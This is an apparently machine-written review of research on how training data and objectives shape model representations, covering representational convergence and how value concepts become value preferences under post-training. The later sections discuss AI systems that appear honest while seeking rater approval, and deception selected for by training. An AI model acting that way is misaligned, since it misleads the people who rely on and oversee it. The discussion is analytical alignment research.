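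One remedy is to sometimes hide nearly all the words. If each word in a 100-word text is hidden with probability 40%, the chance that all are hidden is about 1 in 10⁴⁰. In masked diffusion, where that probability is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the chance is 1 in 101. Cai and Shi show that if a schedule sometimes hides every word, a low enough loss guarantees that the model's distribution is accurate. They also show that no other schedule guarantees this for every possible distribution. Their guarantee applies to a loss that scores the hidden words jointly. Ordinary masked training scores them separately, so when every word is hidden, the loss measures only how well the model has learned how common each word is.

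In a simulation with sequences of 63 symbols, 31 of them visible, training would need an estimated 1.1 billion steps to halve the error in the proportions. When one example in ten left only one symbol visible, halving the error took 776 steps. The simulated model had only this one error to correct, so real training could behave differently.

The limit applies to the frequencies a masked model learns, not to its features. The model needs to distinguish code from prose to fill the gaps, so training should lead it to represent the difference. However, its estimate of how often each one occurs may be wrong.

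### Why months form a circle

Earlier researchers had found that language models represent the months of the year as points on a circle, in calendar order. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive this from word counts. Their proof concerns *word embedding models* such as word2vec, which give each word one fixed list of numbers and learn only from how often pairs of words appear near each other. For words i and j, the relevant quantity is approximately

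Mᵢⱼ = log [ Pᵢⱼ / (Pᵢ Pⱼ) ]

where Pᵢⱼ is how often the two words occur together and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are how often each occurs. M is zero if the words are independent. With enough dimensions, training gives the words vectors whose dot products equal the entries of M.

Take the four seasons, with made-up values that depend only on how far apart two seasons are. Let M be 2 for a season with itself, 1 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. Centring the vectors on their average subtracts 1 from every entry, which leaves 1, 0 and −1. Each season's vector must then have length 1, be at right angles to its neighbours and point directly away from the opposite season. The only arrangement that fits is

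spring (1, 0), summer (0, 1), autumn (−1, 0), winter (0, −1)

up to rotation and reflection. These are four evenly spaced points on a circle, although nothing in the training mentions a circle.

For twelve months, let C(d) be the value of M for months d steps apart. As with pixels in photographs, dependence on distance alone makes the eigenvectors waves, here around the year, with eigenvalues

λₖ = Σ_d C(d) cos(2πkd/12)

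where k is the number of cycles per year. If months occur together less often the further apart they are, the slowest wave, k = 1, has the largest eigenvalue once the average is removed. It comes as a pair, one cosine and one sine, so the two most prominent coordinates of month i are proportional to cos(2πi/12) and sin(2πi/12), which trace a circle. Faster waves add smaller ripples in other directions. The same reasoning predicts an open curve for historical years, which don't wrap around, and a distorted map for American states. Karkada and colleagues found all three patterns in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in large language models.

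The circle of months doesn't depend on months appearing together. After the researchers deleted every month–month entry from the Wikipedia table, the months were still in the right order in embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The use of words such as "ski" and "beach" also varies by season, so each month's position can be recovered from the other words around it, and a handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to do this.

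This is strong evidence that data statistics can determine the geometry of a feature, but the objective also matters. M measures how a word depends on its neighbours, much like Xu and Zheng's measure of how an input depends on its target, because the neighbours are the target in a word embedding model. The same is roughly true of next-word, masked and diffusion training, which all reward a model for learning which words occur together. That may be why changing the objective seems to alter language models' features less than switching from pixels to captions alters those of vision networks.

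Karkada and colleagues conclude that the geometry is largely independent of the task, but they did not test this by training models on the same text with different objectives. Their theory also gives each word a single vector, while a large language model adjusts its representation to the context. When the surrounding words made clear that "May" meant the month and not the verb, the model's circle became rounder from layer to layer. The theory doesn't yet explain this change.

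## Whether agreement between separately trained models shows that data decides

If word counts are enough to put the months on a circle, separately trained language models should all contain the same circle. Researchers often reason in the opposite direction. They find similar representations in separately trained models and infer that the data, or the world that produced it, must have determined those representations.

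### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different objectives, data and kinds of input are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and better models recover more of the reality that produces them.

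Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect models' representations to converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so a model that performs more tasks has fewer to choose from. Larger networks can get closer to the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, and they expect this tendency to grow with network size. The first reason concerns tasks as much as data. They also accept that specialised systems, such as one that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane, might not converge.

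They also prove convergence for an idealised world, a sequence of events in which each event has one photograph and one sentence. Each network learns to distinguish observations that occur close together in time from observations picked at random. In the best solution, the dot product of two observations' representations equals, up to a constant, the measure of co-occurrence that Karkada and colleagues used for pairs of words. Because photographs and sentences correspond one to one, this measure is the same for both, and so are the dot products that the two networks learn. Real captions don't meet this condition, since "my first car" fits many photographs. The proof also assumes that both networks have the same kind of loss, so it shows that data statistics can determine a representation for a given objective, but doesn't cover a change of objective.

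Huh and colleagues measured how alike two models are by how many of an item's nearest neighbours they share. They first compared 78 vision models with various architectures, objectives and training images. Models that did well on more tasks were more alike than weak models were. The researchers then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, giving each image to the vision model and its caption to the language model. Language models that predicted text better overlapped more with vision models. The overlap reached only 0.16, so on average the two models shared fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours, though chance would give about a tenth of one neighbour.

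### Other things the models have in common

Separately trained models are rarely independent. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* that the developers of GPT, Llama and PaLM all used Common Crawl, a huge copy of the web, as well as Wikipedia and books. The models in the vision–language comparison were also all transformers. Their tasks overlap too, partly because researchers often aim to reproduce human abilities, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge.

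As with the vision networks, shared tasks or architectures could explain the agreement between the models instead of data. If the models agree because they learned from the same web pages, data may well have decided their features, but their agreement is weak evidence that they have found a reality behind the data.

Li and colleagues tested whether models learn more similar representations when their data or tasks overlap more. In one set of experiments, they trained pairs of models on datasets that shared a chosen fraction of their examples. In another, both models saw the same pictures, each combining a shape, a digit and a colour, and only the tasks varied. These ranged from no overlap, where one model named the shape and the other the digit, to full overlap, where both named all three properties. More overlap of either kind went with more similar representations in nearly all the models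 and datasets they tried, and the two kinds together had the strongest effect. In the picture experiment, however, the labels also became more detailed as the tasks became more alike, going from at most 10 classes to 800, so some of the added similarity may come from the detail.

Huh and colleagues' own results also suggest that targets matter. CLIP, which learns from captions, overlapped with language models more than other vision models did, and the overlap fell after CLIP was trained further to classify photographs.

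### The choice of test images

How similar two models appear depends on the test images, since they may represent raccoons alike and sunflowers differently. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2025) measured how much similarity scores depend on the images, using 64 vision models and 23 image datasets. On each dataset, they computed a similarity score, centered kernel alignment (CKA), for each of the 2,016 pairs of models. They then correlated the scores from one dataset with those from another to see whether the pairs that were most alike on one were also most alike on the other. Across all pairs of datasets, the correlation averaged 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. Rankings from medical images and from aircraft photographs poorly predicted the rankings on most other datasets.

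How well the similarity rankings carried over from one dataset to another depended mainly on the training objective. They carried over best among self-supervised models, which learn from images alone, and worst between classifiers and models trained on images with text. Model size made some difference, and architecture made little. Although the rankings were most stable among self-supervised models, the image–text models resembled one another more on individual datasets.

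Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions tie a network's features to particular categories, so the features are of little use for other images. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. None of the image–text models were trained on ImageNet, and only image–text models were trained on the largest collections. The researchers also took most self-supervised representations from a different kind of layer, which may be further from the network's output.

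Many pairs of accurate models had dissimilar representations on ImageNet, which limits the claim that good models are all alike. Accurate models did resemble one another on datasets restricted to one kind of subject.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that a claim of convergence also depends on what counts as the same representation. For example, if two representations count as the same whenever a linear map turns one into the other, networks with more units than there are test images will nearly always match, because a linear map with that many weights can fit almost any set of responses to those images.

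### Agreement on neighbours without agreement on distances

Gröger and colleagues found two ways in which model size alone can raise a similarity score. CKA gives inflated scores when models have many units relative to the number of test inputs, and some models in Huh and colleagues' comparison had eight times as many units as there were captions. Researchers also usually report the best match over all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs. For example, there are 768 pairs between a 24-layer model and a 32-layer model.

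To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that images no longer went with their own, and recalculated the best match many times. They took the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed as a threshold c, and converted each real score s to

calibrated score = (s − c) / (1 − c)

or zero if s is below c. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before calibration, CKA correlated at 0.86 with the language models' performance ranking, and afterwards at 0.45. For nearest-neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Distances between neighbours showed no agreement after calibration. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

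A small example shows how this can happen. Two networks with one unit each process six photographs, and the table gives the unit's activity:

| Photographs | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars | 0 and 1 | 10 and 11 |
| Two boats | 10 and 11 | 0 and 1 |
| Two cats | 20 and 21 | 20 and 21 |

In both networks, the nearest neighbour of each photograph is the other photograph of the same kind, so the overlap for one neighbour is 100%. But network A puts the cars twice as far from the cats as from the boats, and network B puts the cars equally far from both. The networks' CKA is only 0.25, compared with an average of 0.20 for randomly paired photographs.

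Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, explain the pattern by describing a representation as a sum over the attributes of the input, such as "red" and "car":

representation = Σ weight × direction + error

An input has the same attributes for every model, but the weight each model gives them depends on its training data, objective and architecture. If the attributes' directions are nearly at right angles and the errors are small, inputs that share many attributes are neighbours in every model, though their exact distances depend on the weights. The theory therefore gives both data and objectives a role, but it assumes that every attribute of an input gets a substantial weight, so it doesn't cover objectives that lead a network to drop an attribute altogether.

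### Larger test sets and longer links

If a set of six photographs includes only two cars, each car's nearest neighbour is the other car because nothing else is closer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that even 1,024 images are too few to test more than broad categories. When the set was enlarged to 15 million, the overlap between nearest neighbours in the vision model DINOv2 and in a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap between two vision models or two language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. With more images to choose from, a car's nearest neighbour in a vision model can be a car in the same pose, while in a language model it is a caption that names the same model of car.

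The overlap did not fall when the researchers compared the nearest 1% of the set instead of the nearest ten items. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the members of a category differently. Longer captions raised agreement, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. Among the newer language models they tested, those with better scores on reasoning and knowledge tests no longer overlapped more with vision models.

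*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026) disputes Gröger and colleagues' contrast between local and global agreement. Of their two scores, only the global one, CKA, depends on distances, so the scores differ in more than scale. To measure global agreement without distances, the study used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. Vision and language models shared a larger fraction of these links as model size grew, even after calibration.

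The study then gave a shared neighbour or link less weight the more the distance involved differed between the two models. When a 1% difference cut the weight by almost two thirds, both scores fell to about 6% of their original values. Such a strict rule was bound to lower the scores, but their growth with model size also weakened, which is more informative. The study concludes that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart those inputs are.

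In October, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the spanning-tree score mostly repeats the neighbour score, because the tree always includes each input's link to its nearest neighbour. In the example of six photographs, each network's tree has five links. The two trees share the three links that join the cars, the boats and the cats, but differ in the two longer ones. In real vision–language pairs, about 88% of the shared links joined nearest neighbours. The other shared links were more common than chance would predict but did not clearly increase with model size.

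Shi and colleagues also attribute at least part of the collapse in overlap that Koepke and colleagues found to a change of scale, since the ten nearest neighbours are closer together in a larger set. The two groups disagree less than this suggests, because models that agreed at every scale would keep their overlap as the set grew. When Shi and colleagues enlarged a test set 64-fold, the overlap fell by about 90% for vision–language pairs and by more than half for pairs of vision models, but hardly at all for copies of one language model trained from different random starting weights.

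### Whether calibration removes the trend

Shi and colleagues' main objection concerns the calibration. If the inputs are paired at random, the average CKA is

√(D_A × D_B) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of inputs and D is a network's effective dimension, roughly how many directions its activity spreads over. With 1,024 inputs and an effective dimension of 100 in both networks, this is about 0.10. For overlap of the ten nearest neighbours, the average is 0.01 for any network.

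Effective dimension varies between layers. Shi and colleagues found that Gröger and colleagues' threshold lies near the highest chance score of any pair of layers, which may not be the pair that matches best. If the threshold grows faster with model size than the best match score does, the calibrated score can fall while the best match score rises. Suppose the best match score rises from 0.30 in a small model to 0.35 in a large one, while the threshold rises from 0.10 to 0.25. The calibrated score then falls from 0.22 to 0.13.

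Something like this happened in three of four families of language models. The table gives the rank correlation between a language model's size and its CKA with vision models:

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When the researchers instead chose the middle or last layer in advance, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any family. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. Their evidence is limited because they had only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA. The neighbour trend is also less secure because it can depend on clipping extreme activations before comparing models, as Huh and colleagues do. Without clipping, the trend for the middle layers of BLOOMZ reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84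 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap.

### The same data with different results

All these studies compare finished models. For two simple kinds of network, Shi and colleagues also proved how training affects which forms of agreement recur from run to run.

The first is a linear network that reconstructs its input through a hidden layer. If one hidden unit tracks brightness and another tracks redness, doubling the activity of the brightness unit and halving its outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged. The reconstruction error therefore doesn't determine how strongly the network represents each feature. Under gradient flow, the random starting weights do, and more data doesn't change this. In simulations that approximated gradient flow, none of the 48 pairs of runs compared at each sample size agreed on neighbours, distances or CKA within the preset tolerances. Penalising large weights or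 starting from very small ones made agreement reliable from 4,096 examples. With that much data, the hidden layers encoded the same subspace under every training procedure, so even the runs that disagreed represented the same features, but at different strengths.

The second case has two networks that learn from the same distribution of matching pairs with different losses. One uses the loss that SimCLR and CLIP share, and the other a *spectral contrastive loss*, which also rewards similar representations for matching inputs. With enough data and under some conditions on the distribution, if the first network puts two inputs at squared distance D, the second puts them at

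2 (1 − e^(−D/(2τ)))

where τ is the constant in the first loss. At τ = 0.5, squared distances of 1, 2 and 4 become 1.26, 1.73 and 1.96. The order stays the same, so the networks agree on every neighbour and every spanning-tree link, but their CKA stays below 1 however much data they see. Agreement on the full order can take a lot of data. In simulations with eight test inputs, no pair of networks reached it with 268 million examples or fewer, while 94 of 96 pairs did with 17 billion.

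A change of loss alone can therefore produce the pattern that Gröger and colleagues describe, in which neighbours match but distances differ. This probably does not explain the pattern in the released models. If it did, a curve that preserves the order of distances would convert one model's distances into the other's, but for pretrained vision and language models, such a curve did hardly better than a straight line. When Shi and colleagues trained ordinary image networks with the two losses on 500,000 images, even the neighbours differed in all 64 pairs.

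### From agreement to cause

Agreement between two models is evidence that they group certain inputs in the same way at a certain scale, but it doesn't by itself identify the cause. It also doesn't settle what a shared feature represents, as Landau and Keren argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026). If a pattern of activity responds to dogs and also to horses in poor light, finding the same pattern in a second model doesn't show which of these it represents. That depends partly on what the rest of the network does with the pattern, and two models can share a feature that neither uses. Landau and Keren conclude that the evidence fits a weaker claim than the Platonic one, namely that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. A structure's usefulness to a model depends on the model's tasks as well as its data.

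Researchers have to vary the data and the objective separately to find the cause, as some did by training networks on identical images for different tasks. Differences in agreement within one set of models are harder to interpret. Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and text embedding models, which represent passages for uses such as search, agree more about common words than about rare ones. They attribute this to smaller estimation errors for words with more examples, which would be an effect of data. But common words also count for more in the average loss, so the objective could also explain the difference.

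## Value concepts: being represented and being acted on

Landau and Keren point out that two models can share a feature that neither uses. This matters especially for values, because a model may recognise honesty well and still not be honest.

Suppose a language model has to continue a story in which a customer asks a car dealer whether a car has ever been in an accident, and it has. The next word is probably "yes" if the story has shown the dealer to be honest, and probably "no" if it has shown him to be a crook. To predict both stories well, the model has to represent the difference between honest and dishonest people. This makes honesty a *value concept*, a feature by which the model can recognise the value. A *value preference* is a tendency to choose in line with the value. Predicting the dealer's answer requires the concept but not the preference, because the model has to predict the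 crook's lie as well as the honest dealer's answer.

A made-up example shows how much representing honesty can differ from acting on it. Suppose that in the training text, honest dealers admit the accident 95% of the time, crooks admit it 10% of the time, and both kinds are equally common. A model that predicts this text perfectly gives "yes" a probability of 95% for an honest dealer and 10% for a crook. If nothing in the story reveals the dealer's character, the probability is 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 10% = 52.5%. The model's concept of honesty is perfect, but its default answer is honest only about half the time. A different mix of dealers, or later training that rewards one of the answers, would change the default but wouldn't have to change the concept.

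Chatbots go through both kinds of training. A *base model* has learned only to predict text, and *post-training* then shapes its behaviour with demonstrations, preference pairs or rewards. Researchers look for value concepts in a model's internal activity and for value preferences in its choices. *Value Drifts* (2025) defines a model's value on a topic by how likely the model is to take each stance when a question calls for judgement. A model has a pro-immigration value, for instance, if it usually supports immigration when asked whether immigration should be stopped. This measure uses only the model's answers, not its internal activity.

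### Alignment by default

A well-known argument holds that if a network learns concepts of human values through prediction, training it to prefer those values could be much easier. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), John Wentworth asks whether ordinary training methods might produce an AI system that pursues human values, even if nobody first works out how to specify them.

The argument starts with a perfect simulation of every molecule in a group of people. The simulation contains all the information about their values, because it can predict whatever they will do. But nobody could point to the part that represents their values, just as nobody could find "tree" in a list of the positions of all the molecules in a forest. Predictive power alone therefore doesn't give a system a usable concept.

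But real networks do have usable concepts. Researchers have found single units or directions that respond to trees in networks that nobody trained specifically to detect trees. Wentworth explains this by calling "tree" a *natural abstraction*, a summary of the information about one part of the world that is relevant to distant parts. The exact position of a molecule in the bark makes no detectable difference a hundred metres away, while the presence of a tree does. A system that can't track every molecule has to rely on such summaries to predict anything far away. As in efficient coding, the feature comes from the structure of the input and a limit on capacity.

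He then extends this to people, arguing that "human" is a natural abstraction like "tree", and that people have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. He estimated about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple internal representation of human values.

Developers next train the system on data about what people want. Such data are always a *proxy*, an imperfect stand-in for human values. But if the system already has a concept of those values, using it is an easy way to do well on the proxy. The hope is that the system will learn to use this concept before it learns the quirks of how people collected the data.

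That requires data good enough to point to human values but too poor to reveal how the raters work. Suppose raters compare pairs of answers and choose the better one, except that in 5% of pairs they choose the worse one because it sounds more confident. Over 20 comparisons, the rule "choose the better answer" fails about once, which could be noise. Over 100,000 comparisons, it fails about 5,000 times, always in favour of confidence, and the rule "choose the answer that raters will pick" fits the data better. Wentworth acknowledges that there may be no data that meet both conditions.

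He gave this second step a 10–20% chance of success if the first succeeds. Multiplying by the first step's 70% chance gives 7–14%, in line with his overall estimate of about 10%. He put the long-term chance at perhaps half that, because the first aligned system would also have to help align its successors.

### Several uses for one concept

The main objection is that a system can use a concept in its model of the world in several ways. A model that represents honesty can use that concept to answer honestly, to write dialogue for a dishonest character, to detect other people's lies, or to predict which answer a rater will think is honest. As long as raters can check the facts, answering honestly and appearing honest produce the same answers and earn the same rewards, so training can't favour one over the other. When raters can't check, the answers can differ, and a more accurate concept of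 honesty makes it easier to appear honest without being so.

Wentworth expected deception to be the main way his scenario would fail. If developers try many training methods and keep the systems that seem to do what people want, they select for the appearance of doing so. He notes that this can happen without the system intending to deceive anyone.

Another problem is that the later training data may point to the wrong concept. A good model of human text probably represents what people value, but also what they say about values and what various groups approve of. The later training data consist of what people say and approve of, so those concepts may fit the data better. One reviewer of the essay similarly distinguished two senses of "human values". The first is what an ideal philosopher would arrive at after long reflection, which the reviewer thought so unfamiliar that they would not recognise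 ten examples of it. The second is the everyday sense, which the reviewer thought easy to learn from text but full of contradictions, so that a system maximising it might mostly produce displays of virtue. The reviewer thought 10% was much too high.

A second reviewer was more favourable, arguing that concepts learned from prediction should reduce the number of examples needed to learn human values. Some examples would still be needed, and someone would still have to decide how they relate to the values. Wentworth later clarified that he was confident that the things people's values concern, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions. He was much less confident that human values themselves are, because people from different cultures disagree about values far more than about what counts as a tree.

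### Moral concepts in base models

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) later tested part of the first step. They looked for five kinds of moral concern from a psychological theory: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They compared seven base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families with their post-trained versions.

For each concern, the researchers used about 200 short scenarios, such as acts of cruelty for the concern of care. They averaged the model's activity over these scenarios and subtracted its average over other scenarios, which gave one direction per concern in each layer. They then gave the models posts from the discussion site Reddit and measured how far each post's representation lay along each direction. In all seven base models, each of the five directions separated posts that people had labelled with its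 concern from other posts. Some of the separations were weak, as the researchers report only that each scored above 0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also picked the layer that worked best for each direction, which tends to raise the scores.

Post-training changed these directions without creating them. It made care easier to separate in one Llama model and made all five concerns harder to separate in one Qwen model. It also changed how strongly the directions could influence answers. The researchers measured this by *steering*, which means adding a multiple of a direction v to the model's activity h while it works:

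h′ = h + αv

They steered the models while the models answered a morality questionnaire. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, the answers shifted steadily in the expected direction as α grew. A push of the same relative size moved the answers about 20 times as much in the post-trained version of Mistral-7B as in its base version, but in the Qwen models it moved them only a quarter to half as much after post-training as before.

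This is fairly good evidence that predicting text is enough to produce some value concepts. It fits the finding by Xu and Zheng that the best features for a task are those on which the target depends, since what people write next often depends on what they consider cruel or disloyal. But the five concerns are categories of moral language, which fall far short of a concept of what people value overall. Steering also shows only that adding to a direction can change a model's answers. The model may not rely on that direction without steering, and answering a questionnaire isn't the same as acting.

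### How reward could attach to a concept

*Shard theory*, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed to explain human values, is an account of how a concept comes to motivate behavior. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), describes values as "shards", which are influences on decisions that are formed by reinforcement and become active in particular situations. For example, when a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system activates, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or to tell a joke. Those thoughts involve the person's existing concept of the friend, so the resulting motivation concerns the friend and not just the pleasant feeling.

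If the same is true of AI systems, pretraining supplies the concepts and reward gives some of them influence over actions. Which ones gain influence depends on what was active when the reward came. A small model shows how. Let h be the activity of the concept "this answer is honest" and s the activity of "the rater will like this answer". Each has a weight, a or b, and the model gives the honest answer with probability

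p = 1 / (1 + e^−(ah + bs))

A standard reinforcement-learning rule changes the weights after the model gives the honest answer and receives reward r:

Δa = η r (1 − p) h  and  Δb = η r (1 − p) s

where η is the learning rate. Both weights start at zero, so p is 0.5. If the answer is honest and the rater likes it, then h, s and r are all 1, and both weights rise by 0.5η. The reward has strengthened honesty and pleasing the rater equally.

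Next, the model gives an honest answer that the rater dislikes, so s and r are both −1. The weight on honesty falls by 0.5η, back to zero, and the weight on pleasing the rater rises to η. If a fact-checker had rewarded the unwelcome answer, both changes would have been reversed. Both concepts were represented from the start, and the training signal determined which one the answers came to depend on. The example also shows why cases where honesty and approval conflict matter so much, even if they are rare.

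In a real network, training changes the concepts as well as their influence on behavior, and nobody has a precise method for finding a shard. Shard theory is also disputed as an account of human values. Critics point out that many of these values are partly heritable, which is hard to explain if reinforcement during a person's life forms them.

### How training on one value moves others

If post-training attaches preferences to concepts that a model already has, the relations between those concepts should help predict the side effects of that training. For instance, training a model to give honest feedback on poems should have more effect on values that the model represents similarly to honest feedback than on other values. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude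 models, such as giving honest feedback on creative work, avoiding padding and refusing to help anyone get around constitutional limits on power.

The researchers started from four base models, two from the Olmo family and two from Qwen, with about 7 billion to 32 billion parameters. They trained separate copies on one value at a time, using two methods:

- In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learned to imitate 5,000 answers that followed the value.
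- In *direct preference optimization*, it learned from 4,000 pairs of answers to make the one that better followed the value more likely than the other. Only 49 of the values had enough pairs. Before this training, the models learned to follow instructions from about 20,000 examples, chosen to have no bearing on any of the 66 values.

To measure preferences, they put each model in thousands of situations where two values called for different actions, and another language model scored how far its actions followed each value. If a is the average score for a value before training and a′ the score afterwards, the effect is

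(a′ − a) / (1 − a) for a rise, and (a′ − a) / a for a fall

Suppose a model scores 0.6 for admitting uncertainty. If training it on honest feedback raises this to 0.7, the effect is 0.25, because the training closed a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. A fall to 0.45 would be an effect of −0.25, because the model lost a quarter of its original score. Models closed 26% to 42% of the gap on average for the value they were trained on, depending on the model and method.

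The researchers derived their predictions from the models before any training on values. For each value, they had the model write answers that followed it and answers that went against it, then took the difference in average activity between the two sets. The cosine similarity between the differences for two values measures how similarly the model represents them. The researchers also tried other measures, including the direction in which the preference loss would push the model's activity.

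Training on one value affected the others, and the best measures based on internal activity had a rank correlation of 0.45 with those effects. Similarity between the values' written definitions had a correlation of only 0.05. An ordinary text-comparison model did much better with sample answers than with definitions, though not as well as the activity-based measures. How a value shows up in behaviour therefore seems to matter more than how people define it.

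A correlation of 0.45 explains only about 20% of the variance. No measure of similarity could have matched the pattern perfectly, because similarity is symmetric, while training on honesty may affect tact more than training on tact affects honesty. Liu and colleagues put the maximum correlation for any symmetric measure at 0.89.

Similarity also helped predict how firmly a model kept to the values it had learned. The researchers trained separate copies of one model on 64 different sets of six values. They then gave each copy a conversation with an inserted reply that violated its values, after which the user asked for more. Copies trained on sets of similar values returned to them more often (correlation 0.43). The similarity of the definitions again predicted little (0.12).

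### Similar maps, different effects

The pattern of similarities between all pairs of values was much the same across the eight combinations of base model and training method, with an average correlation of 0.84. This suggests that much of the pattern comes from pretraining, and that different models learn similar patterns.

The effects of training were less uniform. Liu and colleagues also compared the full pattern of effects between experiments:

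| Experiments compared | Correlation between patterns of effects |
|---|---|
| Different base models, same training method | 0.87 to 0.94 |
| Same base model, different training methods | 0.60 to 0.69 |
| Different base models and different methods | 0.58 to 0.68 |

The patterns changed a lot with the training method but little with the base model. When the methods differed, sharing a base model hardly made the patterns more alike. So even when models have similar maps of values, how a model learns a value affects which other values move with it. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective, because the two methods also used different examples, and the models trained on preference pairs had already learned to follow instructions.

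The similar maps don't show why the models agree either. The models share an objective and may share much of their training text, so, as in the wider debate over convergence, either could explain the agreement. The researchers also used a single language model to label the preference pairs, write the demonstrations, create the test situations and score the results. Any bias in that model would make the patterns of effects look more alike than they are.

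The similarities a model represents between values don't determine whether it acts on those values. If a model represents honesty and admitting uncertainty as similar, training it to be honest should make it admit uncertainty more often, and training it to lie should make it do so less often. Both outcomes are consistent with the same representation, so the post-training examples determine which model the developers get.

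The evidence that the map influences the effects of training is also correlational, because the study did not change how similar two values were in a base model to see whether the effects changed too. Experiments that alter the pretraining text come closer to testing this.

### Information that models share but hardly use

Many models can also represent the same concept without it having much effect on their behavior. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, looked for such a concept in 14 post-trained language models from eight families, using 800 questions on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions.

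They trained a linear probe to predict from one model's activity whether that model would answer a question correctly, then applied the probe to a second model to predict the same thing. The probe was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. The gain is small, but the probe beat that baseline in 78 of the 91 pairs of models, so the models seem to share some information about whether they will get an answer right.

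To test whether the models use this information, the researchers removed it and checked whether the answers changed. For a single direction u of length 1, the operation is

h′ = h − (h · u) u

The dot product h · u measures how much of the activity lies along u, and the formula subtracts that much. If h is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Activity at right angles to u is unchanged, but a linear probe can no longer get any information from the activity along u.

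The removal rarely changed an answer. It changed 1.5% of answers on questions that all the models had answered correctly, but there were only five of these. It changed 5.5% of answers on the 224 questions that at least ten models had answered correctly.

A low figure has other possible explanations. The model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere, or in a form that a linear operation can't remove. The probe was also only three points better than guessing, so the researchers may have removed the wrong directions. The information is also unusual, because activity that predicts a correct answer may only reflect that the question is easy, and a model doesn't need that information to answer it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that shared information can go almost unused than that shared features usually do.

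High figures also need careful interpretation. Usama and Chang found that switching off a single attention head, a part of a language model that brings in information from earlier words, changed up to 63% of a model's answers. They attribute this to general disruption, since a head carries much more than information about correctness. A convincing test has to remove one feature and leave the rest of the processing intact.

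Their comparison of whole representations also suggests that similar representations are poor evidence that two models will act alike. Pairs of models that gave different answers to a question had slightly more similar representations, measured by CKA, than pairs that gave the same answer (0.951 versus 0.906).

For a value concept, even a successful removal test leaves one question open. A model that uses its concept of honesty to please raters depends on that concept as much as an honest model does, so removing it would change the answers of both. Telling them apart takes a test of behaviour in cases where honesty and approval conflict:

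| Model | A probe can read honesty | Removing it changes the answers | Honest when the rater would prefer a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Represents honesty but ignores it | Yes | No | Only by coincidence |
| Uses honesty to please the rater | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prefers honesty | Yes | Yes | Yes |

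## Shaping values through the corpus and through the training method

A developer who wants a model to prefer honesty, not just represent it, can change the training text or the training method. Most chatbots start from next-word prediction, which leaves little choice of method in pretraining, but developers can choose among several methods in post-training.

### What each method learns from

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers by minimising −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to answer y after prompt x. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and a share p of the examples give A. The loss is lowest when the model assigns A probability p, whatever probability it assigned A before fine-tuning.

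For a chosen answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋ to the same prompt, direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises

loss = −log σ( β log [π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x)] − β log [π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x)] )

Here π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before DPO, β is a constant and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). The loss depends only on how far the model has moved from the frozen copy. If A is the chosen answer in a share p of the pairs, the loss is lowest when

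new odds of A = old odds of A × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

With β at 0.1, pairs that favour A 60% of the time multiply the odds of A by about 58. Balanced pairs leave the model's existing preference unchanged, whereas SFT on balanced answers would bring the same model to even odds. Real training usually stops short of these ideal solutions, but they show how the same opinions can have different effects under different methods.

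*Group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO, is a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own answers. It writes several answers to each prompt, a reward function scores them, and each answer gets an *advantage*:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / (the group's standard deviation)

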